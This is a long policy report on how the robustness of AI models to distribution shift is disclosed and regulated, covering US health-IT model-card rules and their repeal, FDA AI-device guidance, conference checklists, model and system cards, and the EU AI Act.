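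Buyers are still better off when a developer states that information is missing than when it says nothing. A hospital choosing between two sepsis tools could see that only one had external results and ask the other developer why. But none of the 31 attributes specifically required the definition of the outcome or when a prediction counts. Those two choices accounted for much of the apparent accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model, so a developer could have completed every entry without revealing the main problem.

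#### Who could see the entries

The entries were for a limited set of users whom each customer identified, so the public had no right to see them. However, developers had to publish information about how they managed their tools' risks, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes. A hospital could read the validation results for the products it had bought, but an outside researcher could not collect and compare the results for all sepsis tools. This also made it difficult to judge the quality of the disclosures.

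Coverage depended on who supplied a tool. ONC's developer guide *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covered any predictive tool the certified developer offered as part of its product, even if another company had built it. If a hospital bought a tool separately and connected it to its records, the certified software only had to provide fields for the same information, which the hospital's chosen users could fill in. ONC considered requiring the software to flag missing entries for such tools but did not adopt that requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. If two hospitals used the same model, therefore, only the one that got it from its record vendor would be entitled to the disclosures.

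### The repeal

ONC proposed HTI-5 on December 29, 2025, less than a year after the disclosure duty took effect. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. After objections, ONC removed only 14 and kept the others, including the privacy and security criteria. It still removed what it called the "model card" requirements. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes all the source attributes, the duty to let users see and edit them, and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

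The California Department of Justice (2026) had opposed this in a letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta. In it, he answers four reasons that ONC gave in the proposal.

ONC argued first that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. National Law Review reports that this claim came from developers, who had an interest in ending the duty. ONC added that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening, recording or changing an attribute. But it wrote this within twelve months of the start date, and hospitals have little reason to publish how often their staff open a page in their record systems. The same lack of evidence after years of use would be a serious objection to any reporting mandate.

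ONC also counted the wrong readers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, a large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed their removal. Some commenters explained that the main readers are the hospital teams that buy software, govern its use and oversee safety. One committee can read a card once and decide for thousands of clinicians, so a low number of bedside views doesn't show whether the cards are useful. Nobody seems to have published a study of what these committees did with them.

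In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and that important information about the model was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. The inquiry shows that hospitals lacked information, but it began more than two years before the disclosures became compulsory, so it does not show whether hospitals used the cards once they had them.

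The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. Members of such a group are more interested in the subject than most, and respondents can say transparency matters without having to act on it. The coalition's own model cards are better evidence, because 36 health systems took part in their deployment without a federal requirement. Their participation still doesn't show that a card changed a purchase or prevented an error.

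ONC's second reason was that the savings and benefits it had predicted for HTI-1 had not materialised, and that no published research showed better evaluation or use of AI. California and ONC disagree about the burden of proof, with California treating the lack of evidence as a reason to revise the cards and ONC treating it as a reason to end them. A trial could have settled more than either argument. For example, ONC could have given some hospitals cards with a standard external test and others the existing cards, then compared which tools they bought. Repeal makes such a comparison harder because it removes the federal format.

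The third reason is stronger. Developers of certified software told ONC that it was "unacceptable" for them to have duties that companies selling similar tools did not have. California replies that certification is a mark of trust that influences the whole industry, and that the least regulated companies should not set the standard for everyone. That is a reason to have a rule, but it doesn't fix the unequal treatment. A mandate covering every predictive tool sold to hospitals would resolve the complaint, though ONC's certification program alone probably couldn't reach all those sellers.

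ONC expected less regulation to encourage innovation. HHS put the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, according to Nonalgorithmic, but this figure covers the whole rule, including many technical requirements unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. Legal 500 reports that ONC expects developers to invest the savings instead of lowering prices for their customers. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that lower barriers to entry will give hospitals more products to choose from, although more choice is less useful if buyers find it harder to tell the products apart.

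#### Where the work goes

Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician groups objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves. A large hospital system can write the 31 attributes into its next contract and employ statisticians to check the answers. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one to read them. Developers can keep supplying the cards, and the better ones may do so, but a hospital with an existing contract can't rely on that.

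Hospitals also remain bound by Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health care. Its rules require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age and certain other characteristics as inputs. California argues that hospitals will find this much harder without the cards. After the change, hospitals must still try to identify these inputs, which developers know but no longer have to disclose.

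Certifying a form doesn't guarantee that its contents are true. The letter mentions the Texas attorney general's settlement with a health-care AI developer he had accused of making false claims about its products. HTI-1 called for disclosure of who had conducted an external test, which at least let buyers distinguish independent results from the developer's own. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new disclosures.

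### What the FDA asks of AI devices

In the final rule, ONC said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. But the FDA does not review many of the tools inside record systems as devices. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, broadly if they can examine the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a product that detects pneumonia on X-rays normally needs the FDA's permission.

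Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The FDA reviews the application but publishes only a summary. In the terms used for robustness mandates, the manufacturer has a duty to satisfy a regulator and a much weaker duty to inform the public.

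In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* about what an application should contain. It recommends that manufacturers:

- keep the test data independent of the training data and describe the source of both, including the clinical sites
- use test data that represent the intended patients and the conditions of use
- report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups, such as age groups, sexes and types of equipment
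- explain how they will monitor performance once the device is in use.

One appendix contains an example model card, with entries for the device's intended use, the data behind it, its performance and its limitations. Another shows how a manufacturer could include such a card in its public summary. The card for the hypothetical pneumonia model could show the 78% at the new hospital and the 61% for patients over 70, whereas HTI-1 would have accepted "not available" for any external result.

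Neither draft nor final FDA guidance legally binds manufacturers, and an applicant may use another approach if it satisfies the law. But a reviewer can ask for missing evidence and delay clearance until it arrives, so these recommendations have more force than a journal's checklist. Manufacturers can more easily omit the public model card, because they can give reviewers the results without putting them in the summary.

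#### What the public summaries contain

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 93 (72%) did not report evaluation at more than one site. Only 41 gave the number of test sites, which was one for four devices and two for eight. Fifty-nine summaries omitted the sample size, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

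*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger study, suggests that gaps persisted. It covered 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). Of the 505, only 145 (29%) had results by sex and 117 (23%) by age group. The two studies counted different things, so one cannot calculate a trend from them.

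Neither study shows how many devices lacked the tests. The FDA may have received multi-site results that the summary left out, and some devices may not need a clinical study. Technical tests might be enough for a tool that only measures distances on a scan, for example. But hospitals see only the summary. Even a regulator that can refuse market access has produced only patchy public reporting, because it gathers evidence mainly for its own decisions.

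### A law built around intended use

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers this intent mainly from the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements. These claims then determine which existing product is a fair comparison, which patients belong in the test, and which errors matter. If a maker says its X-ray product is "for adults with suspected pneumonia," for example, the FDA can request data on those patients.

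The developer of a general-purpose language model may say only that the model answers questions, while doctors use it to suggest diagnoses and patients use it to interpret their symptoms. If the developer makes no medical claims, it generally isn't selling a medical device, however many people use the model for medicine. A company that builds a diagnostic product on the model makes a medical claim and has to support it with evidence about a base model that another company may replace next month.

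*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, identifies this mismatch between device law and general models. Because a general model has no intended use, testers cannot draw up one list of shifts, and the FDA has no application to review. Broadening the definition of a device to include every model that might give medical advice would bring in applications, but the FDA would still have to decide whether to test a model on X-rays, drug interactions, psychiatric emergencies or all of these.

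The federal government has begun to consider another approach. In November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programs, published a plan for clinical AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that CMS wants to work with the FDA on a "competency-based approach" to approving such devices. The phrase suggests that a system with no single intended use would be examined on its skills, much as a medical board examines a doctor.

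The comparison holds only if exam performance predicts performance elsewhere, and distribution shift can prevent that. The roadmap cites a study in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of challenging cases and physicians about 20%. Most patients in a clinic have common conditions, though, so the study doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm about a rare disease. CMS lists inconsistent performance across patient populations among the risks. A competency exam would need cases from different hospitals and patient groups, with a separate score for each, because a single accuracy figure can hide differences between them.

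The roadmap is not binding. It proposes a "better than today" standard, under which a system that improved on current care would not have to be perfect, and it strongly emphasizes monitoring after release. This could allow earlier use of helpful systems, but some failures would first appear in patients, so the case for the standard depends heavily on how quickly monitoring can detect them.

### Monitoring for shift after release

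A hospital can monitor a model's accuracy, but this requires a confirmed diagnosis for each case. Monitoring the model's inputs is easier because it needs no diagnoses. The hospital compares, for example, patients' ages, scanner models or representations of the images with those from an earlier period, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance.

The invented pneumonia model shows how slow the first method can be. Suppose the new hospital knows that accuracy is 78%, and it then falls to 70%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

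$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22} + 0.842\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}}{0.78 - 0.70}\right)^2 \approx 178$$

If radiologists confirm 50 cases a month, detecting an 8-point fall in accuracy takes between three and four months. A 5-point fall would take about nine months. Among patients over 70, an 8-point fall would take almost two years to detect, because they make up only about a fifth of the cases and accuracy among them started at 61%. These figures are optimistic because they treat the starting accuracy as exactly known and allow only one check, at the end. A hospital that checked every month would need a stricter alarm threshold to avoid more false alarms.

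Monitoring inputs can be faster, but an alarm is harder to interpret. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore and colleagues, 2024) tested three detection methods on chest X-rays, using synthetic shifts and one real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. Performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had changed, and detecting a shift depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient characteristics had changed. A monitor may therefore raise no alarm only because a hospital has few patients, which is a problem for the small hospitals that are least able to test a model themselves.

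Inputs can also change without any harm to accuracy. The jump in sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, would have triggered a monitor of the model's outputs whether or not the alerts were right. Such a monitor is probably most useful for deciding when radiologists should confirm more diagnoses. Instead of checking a fixed 50 cases a month, they would check many more in the weeks after a new scanner arrives.

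Monitoring is also harder when a model changes how doctors treat patients. A correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, and the hospital's records will then show a false alarm. A model that works well could therefore appear to get worse, and retraining it on those records could teach it to stop warning about patients like those it had helped. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having clinicians judge a sample of alerts as they occur, or by first running the model without showing anyone its output.

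Congress gave the FDA express authority in 2022 to approve a plan for future changes together with a device, so that a manufacturer can respond to monitoring by retraining a model within agreed limits without a new application. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a slow loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone connects to the software. For predictive tools outside device law, HTI-1 at least required developers to describe how they monitored them, and HTI-5 removes that requirement too. HTI-5 still requires developers to let users give feedback on "evidence-based" tools, which follow set clinical rules, but not on predictive ones.

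In WISeR, a recent Medicare pilot, AI vendors help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic cites records made after launch showing that AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed 58% of the decisions not to approve, though some of these may have been intended referrals to a person rather than errors. The figures don't measure distribution shift, but a hospital could keep the same kind of record for each scanner, ward and age group to see where its clinicians overrule a model most. The public learned the Texas figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, sued for the records.

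## Reporting norms in machine learning: checklists, model cards and system cards

Machine-learning conferences and AI companies have their own reporting rules, which apply regardless of a model's intended use. A conference can reject a paper, but it has no power over a company that launches a product without submitting one.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. Under its paper template (NeurIPS, 2026), the organisers reject papers without the checklist before review. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers and treat them as one factor in their evaluation. However, "No" is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and neither "No" nor "N/A" is generally a ground for rejection. NeurIPS therefore mandates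 the checklist but relies on a norm for what the answers should be.

"N/A" can mean "not applicable" or "not available". In answer to a question about distribution shift, it could therefore mean either that shift is irrelevant to the paper or that nobody tested for it.

The 2025 checklist has 16 questions on subjects such as reproducibility, error bars, computing resources, licences and research on people, but none on distribution shift or performance in subgroups. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) reprints it in full with the paper's answers. The closest passages are in the guidelines under the questions on claims and limitations, which the 2026 template keeps. Under these guidelines, authors' claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalise to other settings, and authors should consider what influences performance. For example, a facial recognition program may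 do badly in low light. Authors could satisfy this by mentioning low light without measuring its effect.

The conference's code of ethics comes closer. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to assess and communicate how well their datasets represent the intended population. Penalties for breaking the code may include removal from review or loss of publication. If the hypothetical pneumonia model were meant for all adults but its developers had only younger patients' X-rays, they would have to say so, but they would not have to find X-rays of older patients and test the model on them.

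*Know Or Not* tests a kind of robustness, namely whether chatbots on Singapore government policies decline to answer when their reference material lacks the answer. Foo and colleagues answered "No" to the checklist question on error bars because the results were not the paper's main contribution. One of their four question sets has 29 questions. If a chatbot behaved correctly on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. The "No" is honest and alerts readers to the missing error bars, but they have to work out the uncertainty themselves.

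### Whether checklists changed papers

The largest study of reporting practices in AI research is *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to classify 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each empirical paper, they recorded whether it documented seven things, such as the code, the hardware and how the data were split. The share of papers that documented at least five of the seven rose from 8% to 43%. The share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

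Documentation was already improving before four of the five conferences introduced checklists, NeurIPS in 2019 and the other three between 2021 and 2023. (The fifth, ICLR, has only an optional statement.) If the checklists had helped, documentation should have improved faster afterwards. It did for 15 of the 35 combinations of conference and item, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

This is a fairly weak test. Some items had little room to improve, since 91% of papers used open data by 2024. The trend after ICML's checklist rests on only two years. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist the longest, five of the seven items improved faster after the checklist than before. But at least five would do so about 23% of the time if each item had an even chance, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

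Hardware was the only item for which reporting improved faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing it had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, and then rose by 11.7 points a year. Authors already know which hardware they used, so asking them is enough, as it was when medical editors sent back incomplete abstracts. But answering a question about distribution shift would often require another experiment.

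Reviewers' opinions of the checklists are mixed. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 said the answers were useful for evaluating a paper. For 36% of submissions, authors considered error bars not applicable to their results, an implausibly high share for an experimental field. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examined a similar checklist for language technology research and found signs that reporting improved at first and then stagnated. About 77% of respondents called that checklist somewhat or very useful. This figure is not directly comparable with the 34% at NeurIPS, where the survey had a separate option for reviewers who had not read the answers.

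More recent evidence shows that some authors put little effort into their answers. EMNLP, a major conference on language technology, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them, each with 23 questions, in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the justifications for "No" to be poor or in bad faith because the text was empty or very short. About 6% of all checklists contained contradictory answers, and 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work.

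"Bad faith" may be too harsh, since a short reason can be a good one. But EMNLP had accepted all of these papers, so weak answers evidently did not prevent publication. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would probably just make weak answers longer. Publishing the answers seems more useful, because outsiders could then find and count the evasions.

The EMNLP checklist has one item related to distribution shift. Authors should document which domains, languages and demographic groups their data cover, but they don't have to report how well a model performs on each.

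### Model cards in theory and practice

Developers provide model cards when they share the model itself. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template covers the intended use, training data and test data. It also has a "factors" field, where the developer lists conditions likely to affect performance and says which of them it tested. These conditions include groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as lighting. Another field gives the results for each factor and for combinations of factors.

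A card for the pneumonia model would list age, scanner and hospital as factors, and its results would include the 61% accuracy for patients over 70. Such a card would already contain most of a robustness report.

Few developers have completed cards so fully. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each section filled in.

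| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, included results. These scores tended to cover a whole test set, so readers could not see the group on which a model performed worst. The researchers found sections by searching for keywords and may have missed some results, and linked papers may contain others. Many of the less popular models are probably experiments that nobody would deploy, so the right-hand column is more relevant to a buyer. Even there, more than half of the cards had no evaluation section.

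These figures are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a newer sample of 100 cards, over 90% of which included evaluation metrics. Developers often mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests but rarely described them in depth. The samples and definitions differ too much to establish a trend, but the newer sample suggests that developers publish scores more readily than they explain when those scores might not hold.

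A Hugging Face employee took an average of 40 minutes each to write detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models, so good documentation may benefit developers slightly. But 40 minutes is only enough to write down what someone already knows, and testing a model on new scanners or older patients would take far longer.

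### What the leading companies disclose

System cards usually include many test results, but companies differ widely in what else they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their flagship models, from training data to effects on society.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
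| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Most companies publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. But they often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before launch. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. This is a serious gap for robustness reporting because readers cannot tell whether a supposedly unfamiliar dialect or type of image was new to the model.

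A low score is evidence about disclosure only. A company may have run excellent robustness tests and kept the results private.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Some of the latest fall may be due to changes in the scoring items and the addition of companies such as xAI and Alibaba. But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Over the same period, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Scores had risen in 2024 largely because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which led them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 items.

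Companies that publish their models' weights are not always open about how they made the models. Among companies that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Outsiders can run their own robustness tests on models with published weights, which partly compensates for a poor report.

System cards can also be hard to interpret. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that companies often omit basic details of their methods. Some cards describe a model as better than the average human without making clear which humans it was compared with. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, readers may not be able to tell whether it lacked the knowledge, received poor prompts or refused because of its safeguards. Robustness results are ambiguous in the same way. A chatbot that scores lower on misspelled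 questions may have misunderstood them or refused to answer more of them.

Companies sometimes alter public benchmarks too. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, into open-ended ones to make the test "harder and more realistic". That is a good reason, but readers can only compare the score with earlier ones if the company documents exactly what it changed.

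### Lessons from social media

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers publish regular reports with the same items for every company. The proposal is based on the transparency reports of social media companies, which cover matters such as government requests to remove posts. Good reports of this kind put the information in one place, organise it predictably and explain its context. But the companies usually choose the items themselves, use different formats and don't explain how they calculated their figures. The proposal would correct all three faults. For robustness, the most important change is that developers would no longer choose the items, because a developer that chooses which distribution shift to report can pick an easy one.

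The history of these reports shows that voluntary norms can weaken even after they spread. Six companies published them in 2012, and 88 technology companies had done so by 2021. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms then declined steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency site.

The EU's Digital Services Act has since made reports compulsory for the largest platforms. In the first round, X had to break down its content moderators by language. It reported over 2,000 with English as their primary language, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several others. A worldwide total would have hidden this, much as average accuracy hides a model's accuracy on its worst group. However, platforms rarely give outsiders enough access to check such numbers. Collecting them is also expensive, and some critics ask whether companies should spend the money on reducing harm instead.

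### STREAM and a version for robustness

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers can use it as a template, and outsiders can use it to grade a system card. It covers only how well a company reports its tests, so a poor test that is thoroughly described can get a good grade.

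STREAM has six groups of questions, most of which would apply to robustness reporting with small changes. The right-hand column contains invented entries for a pharmacy chatbot.

| Subject in STREAM | Robustness version | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| The threat, and which result would confirm it or rule it out | The shift, and the largest acceptable loss, fixed in advance | Customers' spelling mistakes; at most 3 points |
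| Number of test items and method of grading | The same, plus the source of the cases and any overlap with training data | 2,000 customer questions written after training ended, with original and corrected spelling; two pharmacists grade the answers |
| Model version, active safeguards and prompting | The same, plus how refusals count | The version on sale with its standard prompt; refusals count as errors |
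| Performance and uncertainty | Both scores, and an interval for the drop | 91% corrected, 86% original; a drop of 5 points, give or take 1.3 |
| Human performance or another comparison | People or an existing system on the same questions | Pharmacists score 97% on both versions |
| Interpretation | Uses the result supports, shifts not tested, disagreements | Unsuitable for typed questions until improved; only English tested |

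The margin of 1.3 points depends on testing both spellings of the same questions. Suppose the chatbot answers 140 questions correctly only with corrected spelling and 40 correctly only with the original spelling. The drop is then 100 questions in 2,000, or 5 points, and its margin of error is

$$\frac{1.96}{2000}\sqrt{140 + 40 - \frac{(140-40)^2}{2000}} \approx 0.013$$

If a report gave only the two scores, readers would have to treat them as results on separate questions, which would give a margin of 2.0 points. With the exact count, the interval runs from 3.7 to 6.3 points, so the chatbot clearly exceeds its limit of 3.

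A report like this would deserve a high grade even though the chatbot failed. But a developer who tested only extra spaces between words and found no drop could earn the same grade. A robustness version would therefore need to specify which shifts to test and require the developer to list every shift they tested, including those with bad results.

When information is too dangerous to publish, STREAM usefully has the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Robustness reports should need this much less, because knowing that spelling mistakes confuse a chatbot, for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but it could still protect secret test questions or confidential training data.

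### Evidence for claims to be the best

Many papers claim "state-of-the-art" performance, meaning that a method is the best so far. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that such claims often rest on nothing more than the highest average score. He reports that at major conferences, often more than 30% of papers make the claim in their abstracts. He proposes three simple checks for a comparison of two models, A and B, on a benchmark with several tasks:

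- **Effect size:** A's average lead divided by the standard deviation of its lead across tasks. A value of 0.2 or less fails.
- **Win rate:** the share of tasks on which A beats B. A share of 60% or less fails.
- **Breakdown point:** the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost A its lead. A share of 20% or less fails.

Suppose that, across ten tasks, A beats B by 20 points on one and by 1 point on three, and loses by 1 point on the other six. A's average lead is 1.7 points. The effect size is 0.26, which passes, but A wins only 40% of the tasks. Removing the one large win would put B ahead, so the breakdown point is 10%.

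Oh applied the checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. In just over half of about 1,700 pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check. The rate ranged from 39% on MMLU, which has questions from 57 subjects, to 75% on a collection of forecasting tasks. Using absolute instead of squared errors lowered the forecasting rate to 62% for the same models and data.

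These failures don't show that the model with the better average was the wrong choice. In the invented example, B falls 20 points behind on one task, while A is never more than 1 point behind. If that task is diagnosing patients over 70, a hospital should probably choose A, even though A loses most comparisons. Win rate and worst-group performance can therefore rank models differently, so a robustness report that compares models should include both.

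The argument also applies to claims that a model is "robust", which may rest on an average over whichever shifts its developers tested. Developers could instead report how many shifts they tested, how many reduced performance by more than a stated limit, and whether the claim still holds without the most favourable test.

Oh wants conferences to add a question about such evidence to their checklists, because authors who write cautiously are at a disadvantage while others exaggerate. Coakley and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt that another question would help. But the three checks use only scores that authors already have, so the question would resemble the successful one about hardware. It would do much less to get authors to produce scores on a new population.

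### Commercial pressure and secrecy

Companies have reasons, some better than others, to publish less than researchers want, and the simplest is lack of time. McCaslin and colleagues write that developers prepare their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several internal teams or outside testers working under intense pressure. McCaslin and colleagues expect a common template to reduce the work. They also want companies to state how long they had to interpret the results before launch, so that readers can tell when a report came too late to influence the decision to launch.

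A tight schedule is a poor reason to omit the quickest robustness tests. The altered-question tests of six open models in *Brittlebench* took about 300 GPU-hours, so a developer with 100 GPUs could finish them in an afternoon. Tests that need scans from new patients or expert graders can take months, and a developer would have to start them well before the model was finished.

Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, didn't supply the reports that Wan and colleagues requested, so the researchers collected the information themselves. A company can still disclose a lot without submitting a report in the requested format. Anthropic's disclosures satisfied nearly every item that OpenAI's did, as well as some that OpenAI's didn't.

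Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle, especially for training data. Researchers in industry often say that they withhold code or data to protect intellectual property. Listing sources may also help copyright holders sue the company. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. But a developer can report that, say, 3% of a test's questions have close copies in its training data without naming any source. Secrecy is therefore a reason to limit what a report includes about the data, but not to omit the overlap.

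The evidence on how much companies need to withhold is mixed. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index and disclosed six items that no other company did, so a company can evidently publish almost everything and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than consumers do. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their experiments more fully than purely academic ones. They suggest companies may now submit only work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. In that case, conference papers would reveal little about how companies treat their most valuable models.

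Selective testing is harder to detect than a missing report. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases in which companies reported dangerous-capability results only with safeguards on, which can make a model seem safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. In ordinary capability tests, companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models' scores with outdated scores from rivals. Some of these choices are defensible (results with safeguards on describe what most customers will experience), but they leave readers without the other results.

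The transparency index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The incentive to disclose could be even weaker for robustness results. If one developer reports that its model loses 5 points on misspelled questions and its rivals report nothing, some buyers will conclude that the rivals' models are better. A rule requiring all of them to publish results from the same test at the same time would remove that disadvantage, which no company can remove alone.

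## Laws on general-purpose models in Europe and the United States

Neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish results from the same robustness test. The EU's AI Act requires robustness only of products for certain sensitive uses. American state laws on the largest models deal with catastrophes, and the federal tests announced in August 2026 are voluntary and cover hacking.

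### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

Under the Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if it belongs to a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as deciding university admissions or judging creditworthiness. Software that detects pneumonia on X-rays would normally fall into the first group.

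Article 15(1), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(4) requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment.

Neither Article 15(4) nor Article 15(5) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act mentions distribution shift. Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that Article 15(4) covers it, because Article 15(5) deals with deliberate attacks and leaves unintended causes to Article 15(4). Their examples of a shift include a hospital's new X-ray machine. This reading is convincing, because a new machine changes the environment in which the system operates. But the duty doesn't apply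 until December 2027 at the earliest, so courts have had no occasion to confirm this reading.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. Nolte and colleagues take "as resilient as possible" to define what "appropriate" means for robustness, but other articles soften the requirement. Providers, the Act's term for the companies that develop and sell these systems, may consider the intended purpose and the state of the art, balance robustness against other requirements, and leave an acceptable residual risk. The text doesn't make clear whether the hypothetical pneumonia model, whose accuracy falls from 92% to 78% at a new hospital, would break the law. Its provider would probably be breaking the law if rival products lost only 5 points, but probably not if they all lost 15.

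Providers also choose how to measure accuracy, and a convenient measure can make a model look more robust than it is. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this "robustness hacking". In the following invented example, 10% of patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia.

| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases caught | 90% | 60% |
| Patients without pneumonia correctly cleared | 92% | 94% |
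| Overall accuracy | 91.8% | 90.6% |

A provider that reported overall accuracy would show a drop of about 1 percentage point, even though the software now misses four in ten cases instead of one in ten.

Two less prominent articles do more than Article 15 to bring about testing for distribution shift. Under Article 10(4), training and testing data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. A company that sold pneumonia software across Europe would struggle to satisfy both articles with data from only one hospital's patients, although it would still set the thresholds itself.

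Article 13 is the closest EU law comes to requiring a robustness report. The instructions for use given to customers must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested "and which can be expected". They must also state any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect those levels and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people.

The word "foreseeable" prevents a provider that never tested its software on a second make of scanner from pleading ignorance, since anyone can foresee that hospitals own different scanners. But the provider might try to comply by writing one sentence warning that accuracy may vary by scanner, which would give a hospital no figures to compare.

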